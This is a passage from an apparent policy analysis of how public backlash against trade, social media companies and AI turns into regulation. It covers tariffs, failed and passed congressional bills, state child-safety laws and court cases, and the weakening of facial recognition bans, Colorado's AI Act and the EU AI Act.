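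Republicans' views swung the most, though probably not in reaction to protection. In Trump's first term, 66 to 78% of them called trade an opportunity. That share was 44% in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Views of Foreign Trade Nearly Back to Pre-Trump Levels* (2022), and 74% by 2026. Gallup's *Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority* (2026) attributes these shifts to confidence that Trump would negotiate better deals than Biden. So the overall trend looks thermostatic, but part of it is Republicans trusting their own president. Democrats moved more as the thermostatic model predicts, from 71% in 2024 to 86% in 2025, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Trade War Keeps Cost-Conscious Americans on the Edge of Their Seats*.

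Gallup's wording also lets supporters of tariffs give the favorable answer, because it mentions exports. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' 2025 survey, 78% of Republicans saw tariffs as an effective tool of foreign policy. The Council's question about trade restrictions is closer to a measure of relative preference. The share of Americans who wanted no restrictions rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, so demand for protection fell, but the president and the policy changed in the same year.

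Responses to Pew's trade questions depend heavily on wording too. In 2024, 65% called trade agreements a good thing, yet 59% said the country had lost more than it gained from increased trade, according to WITA's *Majority of Americans Take a Dim View of Increased Trade With Other Countries*.

### Why the tariffs stayed

The most important reason is probably that few people vote on trade. It was never a top priority for most Americans in polls from 2007 to 2017, according to Pew Research Center (2020). Gallup (2026) found that at most 1% named it as the country's most important problem in any month from November 2025 to May 2026, even though tariffs then covered almost all imports. Some of the 15% who named inflation in May may have been thinking of tariffs. Trade can affect elections through prices even if few people vote on trade itself.

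Tariffs also stay in force by default. Customs officials go on collecting them under a new president who takes no action, and Congress would have to override a veto to remove them against the president's wishes. An audit rule for AI companies would be less secure, because it has no effect unless an agency keeps enforcing it.

Tariffs also create defenders. Under the 1974 law, tariffs for unfair trade practices end after four years unless an industry that benefits asks to keep them. In 2022 many companies and trade associations with money at stake asked, so the tariffs on China continued despite the four-year limit. The government also has reasons to keep tariffs. The Treasury "swelled with revenue" from them in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration races to rebuild US tariff wall* (2026). A president who gives up a tariff also loses bargaining power.

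Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson found that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 had no sizable effect on employment in the industries they protected. Foreign retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. People in the protected areas nevertheless became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. A tariff can apparently win votes without bringing back jobs, which gives politicians of either party a reason not to repeal it.

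### Public hostility or party leaders?

Another interpretation is that politicians caused the turn against trade and voters followed them. Republicans were the more pro-trade party for most of the 2000s. In May 2015, 56% of them told Pew that trade agreements had been good for the country. By October 2016, after Trump had made opposition to these agreements a signature issue, the figure was 29%, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for free trade agreements rebounds modestly, but wide partisan differences remain*. Chinese imports had stopped surging years earlier, so no new economic shock explains the 27-point fall. By 2018 the figure was back at 59%, according to WITA. The party could hardly have gained and lost enough voters to explain changes this fast.

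The 2016 exit poll is weak evidence for the other side. According to *Polling News*, 42% of voters said trade takes away American jobs, and Trump won 64% of them. Some of these voters may have chosen Trump because of trade, but others may have come to dislike trade because they supported Trump.

The studies of Chinese imports are harder to dismiss, because Trump's speeches could not have affected what a town's factories made in 1990. But they don't show that places hurt by imports had to turn to him. Yi Che and colleagues found that in congressional elections in the 2000s, counties more exposed to competition from China had moved toward Democrats, who were then more likely than Republicans in Congress to vote for limits on trade. Voters in these places seem to have been willing to support whichever party offered them protection.

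The job losses probably gave politicians an opportunity, and party leaders decided when and how to use it. The TPP was in trouble whoever won in 2016, since both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump had rejected it. Broad tariffs were much more Trump's own choice, and he had been calling for them since the 1980s. A presidential candidate who makes restricting AI a central promise would therefore be a more important sign than a few more points of hostility in national polls.

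### Job losses from technology

Whether AI could have the same effect on politics depends partly on whether voters react to machines as they do to imports. Battiston and colleagues, who ran the petition experiment, also review two studies of this question. Borwein and colleagues found that automation and AI don't increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers the way moving jobs abroad does. Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. This changed support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

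An experiment by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik had a similar result to Borwein's. They asked people how the government should respond to layoffs at a factory, and varied the cause. Demand for trade protection was greatest when the jobs had moved abroad, especially to a poorer country. People may find it easier to blame a foreign competitor than a machine.

In actual votes, however, support for Trump in 2016 was higher in areas that had adopted more industrial robots, according to Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen. They calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure to robots had stopped growing in the years before the election. The trade study's calculation also gave her these three states, plus a fourth. Both results can be right because the margins were so small.

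The two kinds of evidence are compatible if people who lose work to machines become angry but vote for remedies aimed at something else, such as tariffs. Voters may find it easier to assign blame for AI than for robots, because a few famous companies are behind it. Anelli's result suggests that workers who see the threat to their own job want rules on the technology, but it measures what they support in a survey, while Borwein's is about the candidates they would choose. Severe job losses from AI could therefore change elections without producing an AI law.

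### The four links, two decades apart

| Link | Movement of the 1990s | Tariffs since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Weak: most Americans saw trade as an opportunity by 2000 | Weak: favorable views were near record levels when the tariffs arrived |
| Salience | High among unions and activists, low among most voters | Low nationally, perhaps higher in a few industrial states |
| Enactment | Stopped some negotiations, restricted no existing trade | Strong, but by presidential order |
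| Survival | Congress restored fast track four years after rejecting it | The 2018 tariffs on China are durable; most of those from April 2025 lasted less than a year |

The case does not fit the chain from persistent hostility to law well, because enactment was the link that worked best and it hardly depended on the others. The eighteen-year gap arose because the Seattle protesters objected mostly to harms they expected, and the largest wave of job losses came after China joined the WTO. By the time a major candidate took up the cause of the places that had lost out, the protests were long over and many of the voters who mattered had never taken part.

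AI could follow a similar path, in which today's opponents of data centers lose interest and people who lose jobs in the 2030s take their place. If Congress has passed no binding federal law by the end of 2028, that will be weak evidence about what happens in the following decade. One case isn't enough to estimate how long such a delay usually lasts, and AI may spread through the economy faster than Chinese imports did. Trump could also act quickly because Congress had given presidents power over tariffs decades earlier. No comparable law lets a president impose safety rules on all AI developers, so a candidate who won on that promise would still need Congress.

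## The backlash against social media companies

Americans have distrusted social media companies for most of a decade, but Congress has passed no general law to regulate them. Social media is a closer precedent for AI than nuclear power or trade, because Meta and Google, two of the main targets of the backlash, also develop AI and deal with the same committees in Congress.

### How opinion turned

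In 2015, 71% of Americans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By July 2019 that share had fallen to 50%, and the share who saw a negative effect had risen from 17% to 33%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact*. Positive views fell by similar amounts in both parties.

Many people blame the fall in Pew's figures on the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, held the data of millions of Facebook users. A personality quiz had collected it from the people who took the quiz and from their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all. UPI (2019) linked the fall to this and other scandals. Two polls four years apart can't show how much the scandal contributed, because Russian interference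 in the 2016 election and growing complaints about political censorship happened in the same period.

Opinion of technology companies later recovered a little. *Small and large businesses, banks, and technology companies* (Nadeem, 2024) reports that Republicans' positive views fell from 58% in 2019 to 38% in 2021, then rose to 49% by early 2024, compared with 58% among Democrats. (Pew's July 2019 survey put Republicans at 44%, so the two sets of figures don't form one series.) Opinion of social media did not recover. *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) found that 64% of Americans thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country, the same share as in 2020. The share who thought social media companies had too much political power rose from 72% to 78%.

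Pew also asked whether the government should regulate major technology companies more than it does now, which measures people's views relative to current regulation. The 2020 figure comes from *56% of Americans support more regulation of technology companies*, a summary by the New Jersey Business & Industry Association (NJBIA).

| | May 2018 | June 2020 | April 2021 | 2022 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
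| Want more regulation | 51% | 47% | 56% | 44% | 51% |

The thermostatic model predicts that demand for regulation will stay the same if people's wishes don't change and no major law passes. The identical figures for 2018 and 2024 fit that prediction well, but the swings in between don't. Among conservative Republicans, support for more regulation fell from 59% in April 2021 to 35% about a year later, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S.* Facebook and Twitter had suspended Donald Trump's accounts three months before the first poll, and anger about the suspensions probably drove much of the demand for regulation that spring.

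### What Congress passed and what it didn't

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, first testified to Congress in April 2018, and dozens of hearings followed. At one in January 2024, he apologized to parents whose children had died after being harmed online. The hearings led to little legislation.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Highest vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTA (2018) | Makes websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking | House 388–25, Senate 97–2 | Law |
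| TikTok divestment law (2024) | Bans TikTok unless its Chinese owner sells it | House 360–58, Senate 79–18, as part of a foreign aid package | Law |
| Take It Down Act (2025) | Makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a complaint | House 409–2, Senate without objection | Law |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Limits what data companies can collect | House committee 53–2 | No floor vote |
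| American Innovation and Choice Online Act (2022) | Stops the largest platforms from favoring their own products | Senate committee 16–6 | No floor vote |
| Kids Online Safety Act, KOSA (2024) | Makes platforms take care to prevent harm to minors | Senate 91–3 | No House vote |
| COPPA 2.0 (2026) | Extends children's privacy rules to teenagers | Senate without objection | Not law |
| KIDS Act (2026) | Requires "reasonable policies" against some harms to minors | House 267–117 | Not law |

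The three laws are narrow. FOSTA and the Take It Down Act deal with sexual abuse, which almost nobody defends, and the TikTok law dealt with a foreign company. Foreigners seem to have been easier to blame, as in the experiments on layoffs.

Two of the three also show how little a statute can do without enforcement. By March 2021, federal prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offense only once. The law has been in force for eight years under presidents of both parties, so it counts as lasting if judged by dates alone, but it has had more effect through websites closing their personal ads than through prosecutions. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law unanimously in January 2025. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the order for a year, until investors took control of the American business in January 2026. A future president could also decline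 to enforce an AI statute.

### Why large majorities weren't enough

Few people chose a candidate because of social media, so a party leader could block a popular bill with little electoral risk. The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* quotes Josh Withrow, an opponent of KOSA's main provision, who thinks House leaders' willingness to defy a popular uprising shows how extreme the provision is. It may equally show that they didn't expect to lose many votes.

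The parties also disagreed about what the problem was. In Pew's 2024 survey, 93% of Republicans thought social media sites probably censor political views they dislike, and 71% thought big technology companies favor liberals. Democrats were less worried about censorship, and their politicians more often wanted platforms to remove falsehoods and hate speech, so one law could not easily satisfy both parties.

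In the same survey, 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans wanted more regulation of technology companies. If each party makes up about half the public, those groups are 30% and 22.5% of the public, which together is a majority for more regulation. But a rule that appeals only to the Democrats in that majority starts with 30% support. Support for AI regulation could split the same way if one party wants rules on bias and job losses and the other wants rules on political slant.

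Even when the parties agreed on a bill, committee chairs and floor leaders often stopped it. The privacy bill of 2022 would have overridden most state privacy laws, including California's. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, objected, and so did Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, never scheduled a floor vote on the antitrust bill. After the Senate passed KOSA in 2024, House leaders shelved it. A Republican leadership aide told Axios that the bill had a noble goal but would probably restrict free speech (*House leadership punts kids online safety to next year*, 2024).

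The 2026 attempt got further. In March a House committee approved the KIDS Act with no Democratic votes (The Washington Times, 2026). In June the committee's leaders agreed on a version that lets states pass stricter laws, and the House passed it with 69.5% of the vote under a procedure that requires two-thirds. The House and Senate have also settled a disagreement over when a platform is responsible for knowing that a user is a child.

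Lawmakers still disagree about the *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. KOSA would impose one for harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety, but the House bill would not. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes objections to each version. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator behind KOSA, calls the House version "toothless", and critics say its weaker standard would protect companies from lawsuits. Free-speech groups say that either approach would push platforms to delete lawful material and check everyone's age.

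Senate politics and scheduling make this harder. In July 2025 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected KOSA to suffer because Blackburn had just helped defeat a moratorium on state AI laws that Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, supported. Cruz's committee approved KOSA unanimously (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), but only in August 2026, three months before the midterms. The majority leader then had to decide whether the bill was worth several days of floor time for cloture. Experts cited by The Record thought the bill was unlikely to pass before the session ends in January 2027, though it could pass after the elections.

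The bill's popularity also made it useful for bargaining. In June the White House and Blackburn were discussing a deal in which Trump would support KOSA and Congress would override some state AI laws. The plan met resistance from several sides, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

Lobbying is the first explanation most people give for the bills' failure, and its effect is the hardest to measure. Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, the year the House shelved KOSA. But Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed the bill, and civil liberties groups that often criticize Meta opposed it. Lobbying probably mattered most on the antitrust and privacy bills, which directly threatened the companies' profits and had fewer grieving parents campaigning for them.

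### Where constraint arrived

The EU adopted its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, in 2016, before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so the law was not a response to it. It took effect two months after the scandal broke. Regulators have used it against large companies, and in 2023 they fined Meta €1.2 billion. In July 2022 the European Parliament voted 539 to 54 for the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. It also voted 588 to 11 for the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors. The European Commission has since fined Apple, Meta and X under these laws, although it has also proposed loosening some of the EU's digital rules.

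European courts give companies less free-speech protection than American courts do, and the EU has no equivalent of the filibuster. Regulation was also easier because most of the companies were American, so the people who bore the costs had few votes in Europe.

California passed a privacy law after the scandal, more to avoid a ballot measure than because legislators were angry. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had paid to collect signatures for a privacy measure on the November 2018 ballot, and offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a similar law. The legislature passed one unanimously on the last possible day. California had avoided a stricter ballot measure on nuclear power in much the same way in 1976. In 2020 voters strengthened the privacy law and created an agency to enforce it. The law has been in force for almost seven years, but Democrats have governed California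 throughout, so its durability under another party is untested.

State laws to protect children online have done worse because companies can challenge them under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, brought most of the cases.

| Law | What it requires | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2022 | Platforms must design their services with children's interests in mind | Judges blocked it in 2023 and again in 2025 |
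| Arkansas, 2023 | Parental consent for minors' accounts | A judge struck it down in 2025 |
| Ohio, 2023 | Parental consent for users under 16 | A judge struck it down in 2025 |
| Texas, 2023 | Age checks on pornographic websites | The Supreme Court upheld it 6–3 in 2025 |
| Mississippi, 2024 | Age checks and parental consent on social media | The Supreme Court let it take effect in 2025 while the case continued |

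Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted to let the Mississippi law take effect, but he wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. Age checks for ordinary social media are therefore at greater legal risk than age checks for pornography, which are fairly safe. Lawsuits can delay enforcement of a popular state law for years.

Australia went furthest when its parliament banned social media accounts for under-16s in November 2024, eight days after the government introduced the bill. Both main parties supported the ban. Platforms face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. By mid-January 2026, about five weeks after the ban took effect, they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The ban has been in force for less than a year, so it is unclear whether it will last.

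### The trials of 2026

American social media companies faced their largest losses in court in 2026, under existing laws. On 24 March a jury in New Mexico found against Meta. The next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who started using their services as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The award was only $6 million, but thousands of similar claims were pending. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

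In August a federal trial began in Oakland over claims against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. A week later Meta agreed to settle with 47 states for $17 billion. According to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), the terms include a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours, better age checks, and limits on showing "like" counts. Once a court enters these terms as an order, they fully count as a policy constraint, and they are stricter than anything in the House bill.

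The plaintiffs had two advantages over Congress. First, they challenged the design of the products rather than what users posted, which made it harder for the companies to rely on free speech or on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for users' posts. Second, no committee chairman could block the case. The states relied on their consumer protection laws and on a 1998 federal law against collecting young children's data without parental consent. An attorney general of either party could bring such a case, and a bipartisan group led the investigation.

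The $17 billion settlement is only about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue, a share similar to that of the $5 billion fine the Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook in 2019 after Cambridge Analytica. The new restrictions don't bind TikTok, YouTube or Snapchat. That could give Meta a reason to support a federal law that imposes the same restrictions on its competitors, although it hasn't promised to do so.

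### Was the anger shallow?

Some people think the public was never very angry. The investor Erik Torenberg called the techlash, journalists' name for the backlash against technology companies, "a fight between media and tech". The idea has some basis, since Google and Facebook had taken much of the advertising that used to pay for newspapers. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* similarly blames opposition to driverless cars and data centers on misplaced fears and on established interests that exploit them.

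Several polls support this view. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) found that in early 2026, 35% of Americans said social media had a positive effect on their own lives and 30% said it had a negative one. People who think a product harms the country but not themselves have little reason to change their vote over it. Public demand for regulation also isn't settled, because the majority view reverses with the wording of the question. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* found that in late 2025, 56% opposed any federal role in regulating the major platforms and 32% favored one, while a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in DZRH's *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies* found a clear majority in favor of stronger oversight.

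David Dagan of the Niskanen Center disagrees with Torenberg. He points out that about half of Americans have consistently wanted more regulation of technology companies, and that nearly 80% think social media companies have too much power. Dagan thinks digital media make it easy to spread outrage but hard to build a lasting movement. In his account, the public was angry, but nobody organized that anger well enough to get past the people who could block a bill.

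The best evidence that some of the anger was deep concerns children. Between 2023 and 2026, support for parental consent rose from 81% to 85%, for age checks from 71% to 78%, and for limits on minors' screen time from 69% to 78%, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten adults would ban under-16s from social media, and that more people support than oppose a ban in both parties. Child safety also had persistent advocates. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son killed himself after cyberbullying, has traveled from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to lobby for KOSA.

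The view that the backlash was shallow is therefore about right for the general techlash of 2018 to 2022, when critics complained variously about privacy, monopoly and censorship and never agreed on a remedy, but it is wrong for the backlash over children. The jury verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, since jurors hear weeks of testimony that most voters never will, and Meta may have settled partly to keep Zuckerberg off the witness stand. But the verdicts still carry some weight because jurors are ordinary people, not an elite.

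Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that public alarm about a technology usually leads to regulation. Social media fits this pattern only over many years, and only if action by states, courts and foreign governments counts.

### Children and chatbots

In 2026, politicians of both parties said they were acting on children's use of AI because they had failed to act on social media. "We made this mistake with social media companies," Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, told Semafor. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, are working on a bill that would set strict age limits and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots have sexual conversations with minors or encourage them to hurt themselves. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, wants to move the argument "away from speech and toward public health",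 which is a sensible response to the court cases.

The timing supports this claim, though politicians have obvious reasons to make it. Facebook opened to anyone over 13 in 2006, and no state required parental consent for minors' accounts until Utah did in 2023. California passed a law on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in October 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many chatbots away from children altogether. Washington and Oregon passed laws on companion chatbots in early 2026.

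Federal child-safety bills now cover chatbots as well as social media. The House's KIDS Act would require parental controls on chatbots, and the bills that the Senate committee approved in August also cover them, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. OpenAI supports some age restrictions, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Semafor that children's safety is what the public cares about most. Companies can support a child-safety law without accepting any limits on how they develop more powerful models, and legislators who vote for such a law can tell voters that something has been done about AI.

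It is also unclear whether the chatbot laws will do better in court. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit over her son's death, declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. If higher courts hold that it is, the chatbot laws could be blocked, as the Arkansas and Ohio social media laws were.

### Scoring the case

The backlash was highly persistent. Views of social media's effect on the country were as negative in 2024 as in 2020, and concern about children kept growing after that. The issue had low salience among voters in general, but high salience among a small group of parents and the attorneys general who took up their cause.

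Whether the backlash became law depended on the institution. Australia and the EU passed broad rules with large majorities, and American states passed many laws that judges then blocked. Four Congresses in a row, from the one sitting in 2018 to the one that ended in January 2025, passed no general law on privacy, competition or child safety for platforms. The fifth ends in January 2027.

It is harder to judge whether these measures will last, because few have been in force for long. Europe's and California's privacy laws are both more than five years old and still enforced. The settlement with Meta may last longer than either, since 47 attorneys general have an interest in making the company comply, but it will not face a change of party in the White House before 2029.

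## AI rules that were passed and then cut back

Legislators have already weakened several AI rules, some before they took effect. This section examines American bans on police use of facial recognition, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and the European Union's AI Act of the same year. If the thermostatic model explains the cuts, public demand for the rules should have fallen once government acted. If quiet politics explains them instead, people still wanted the rules but weren't watching when police or companies asked for changes.

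### Police facial recognition

Police use facial recognition software mostly to identify suspects in photos by comparing their faces with a database. In 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own government from using it, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). Studies had found the software less accurate on Black people, and the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 added momentum to the case for bans. About 18 cities had banned police use by the end of 2020 and five more did so in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*.

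Many of these bans had gaps. The Markup (2021) reviewed 17 of them and found that some police departments thought they could still use matches made by other agencies. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, read the city's ban this way, though a lawyer at the ACLU, a civil liberties group, said the text had no such exception.

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*). Murders then rose sharply. By 2022 only 25% of residents called the city safe, 10 points fewer than in 2021, according to Audacy. That July the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use the software in investigations of violent crime, with support from the mayor and a number of civic groups (Police Magazine, 2022). Two weeks later the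 council voted 6 to 0 to add safeguards, but dropped a requirement for a judge's approval because judges objected (The Lens, *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, 2022).

In Virginia, lobbying mattered more. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) reports that software companies had little say in the state's 2021 ban, but their lobbyists came prepared the next year. Lashrecse Aird, the legislator behind the ban, said the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country. Since July 2022, Virginia's police have been allowed to use any facial recognition software that scores at least 98% on a federal accuracy test, with little variation between demographic groups.

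| Place | Original rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Ban, 2020 | Council allowed use for violent crimes in 2022 |
| Virginia | Ban on local police use, 2021 | Legislature replaced it with an accuracy standard in 2022 |
| Vermont | Near-total ban, 2020 | Legislature made an exception for child sex crimes in 2021 |
| California | Ban on use with body cameras, 2019 | Expired in January 2023 under a sunset clause |

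Vermont and Virginia were the only states that had banned police use of facial recognition outright, according to the trade magazine SDM, and both loosened their bans within about a year. City bans have lasted much better, and about 20 probably still stand in 2026. That estimate assumes that 23 cities had bans at the end of 2021, subtracts New Orleans, adds Anchorage, which passed a near-total ban in April 2023, and allows for a few repeals that drew little notice. It is approximate because the published lists are out of date or count different things. EFF, a digital rights group, names 17 bans but still includes New Orleans. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 23 local governments and 13 states, but includes laws that allow the technology with conditions.

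The state bans may have fallen first because a company needs only one win in a state capital to lift a ban for every police department in the state, but has to overturn city bans one at a time. Two states are a very small sample, though.

Milder limits spread while the state bans were shrinking. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counts 12 states that restricted police use in 2022 and 15 by the end of 2024. Montana and Utah became the first to require a warrant. In February 2026, Milwaukee's police chief dropped a plan to acquire facial recognition software and banned its use, a day after residents testified against the plan for almost three hours (ACLU of Wisconsin, *Calls for accountability after Milwaukee police chief announces facial recognition moratorium*, 2026). But the ban is only a police order, so the next chief can withdraw it.

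Rising crime gave opponents of facial recognition bans their best argument, but it can't fully explain why some bans were cut back. Murders rose in most big American cities in 2020 and 2021, yet nearly all the cities with bans kept them. The software also did little for New Orleans at first. In the nine months from October 2022, police there used it 13 times, got five possible identifications, two of them wrong, and made no arrests as a result.

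Two surveys suggest that most Americans never wanted a ban on police use of facial recognition. In 2019, 56% trusted the police to use it responsibly, according to Biometric Update's *Majority of U.S. adults support police facial biometrics use*. In a survey published in March 2022, before either reversal took effect, 46% thought widespread police use would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad (Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*). The questions differ, so the two surveys don't show a trend. In terms of the thermostatic model, they suggest that the bans went further than the public wanted.

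Most people did want limits on police use of facial recognition. In the 2022 survey, 68% objected to police scanning people as they walk down the street, and 70% said a match alone should not be enough for an arrest if there was a small chance of error. Virginia's replacement law, which prohibits real-time surveillance and doesn't let police use a match as probable cause for a warrant, is arguably closer to public opinion than the ban was.

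Local polls in New Orleans point the same way. In the New Orleans Crime Coalition's *Annual NOPD Citizens Satisfaction Survey 2025* (2025), 68% of residents supported letting police identify suspects with facial recognition software, up from 62% a year earlier. Support was higher among Black residents (78%) than white residents (57%), although the campaign for bans had been largely about racial bias. Biz New Orleans' *NOLA Coalition Sees Bright Side of Recent Crime Survey* reported 71% support in an earlier survey. The share who called the city safe had risen to 54% by 2025, so support for the software stayed high even as fear of crime eased. But the 2025 result may overstate support, because the sponsor wants more policing, the question didn't mention errors or tracking, and ten inmates had just escaped from the city's jail.

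None of these surveys covers the months before the 2020 ban, when support for the police was under the most strain. Opinion in New Orleans may have turned against the software and then back again. A simpler explanation is that the protests drew more attention to police abuses for about a year, long enough for activists to get bans that went further than most residents wanted.

For two years, New Orleans police secretly used live facial recognition through Project NOLA, a private network of about 5,000 cameras, although city law prohibits using the technology for surveillance. The system played a role in dozens of arrests. The city council declined to pass a law endorsing it, but emails from November 2025 show officers still sending photos to the network, according to Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*. The police department dismissed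 a privacy researcher's complaints on the ground that asking a private group to run a search was not a "use" of the technology. The prohibition remains in force, but the police department decides whether its own officers have broken it, so it would fail the test of durability.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law was broader than any facial recognition ban. It covered "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and similar matters. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those that used them also had to carry out impact assessments every year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, expressed "reservations"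 when he signed the law in May 2024.

Businesses objected to the law's broad scope, the burden on companies adopting AI and the uncertainty about how to comply (Byte Back, 2026). Legislators tried to amend the law in spring 2025 and failed. In a special session that August, they postponed its start from February to June 2026, which gave opponents another regular session to change it.

In April 2026 the legislature was running out of time to pass a narrower replacement that a bipartisan committee had drafted. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, had sued to block the original law. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel. It argued that the law's diversity provisions violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement.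 The replacement passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. Companies must still tell people before using an automated system to make an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable result, and offer a human review on request, according to Mondaq. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

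Colorado's replacement AI law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, the third start date for the state's AI rules. Business groups are already asking for a later one. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies should get at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. xAI's lawsuit could also delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

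Public opinion probably didn't drive Colorado's repeal. Most Americans still thought AI was under-regulated in 2026, and a thermostatic fall in demand for regulation in Colorado alone would be odd, because residents never lived under the law. They could still have relaxed when they heard it had passed, as Americans did when Congress announced defense budgets. Checking this would require polls that asked Coloradans the same question in 2024 and 2026. Companies and federal officials did apply pressure at every stage. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to concern about overregulation, also visible in Trump's efforts to override state AI laws and Europe's decision to delay its own rules.

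The votes may have been lopsided because legislators saw no electoral risk in weakening a law that few voters had heard of. Legislators may also have concluded that annual paperwork did little for applicants and that notice and human review did more. Both explanations are probably true, and both are consistent with the law not yet having helped the people it was meant to benefit.

### The EU AI Act

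The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were scheduled to start in stages over the next three years. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document them, and developers of the most powerful models have extra safety duties. The longest list of duties covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or assesses loans. Their developers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and check that each system meets the rules before selling it.

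In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that included a delay to the high-risk rules (Euronews, 2025). The Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval on June 29, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start (Cooley).

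| Provision | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; December 2026 for those already on sale |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 |
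| High-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

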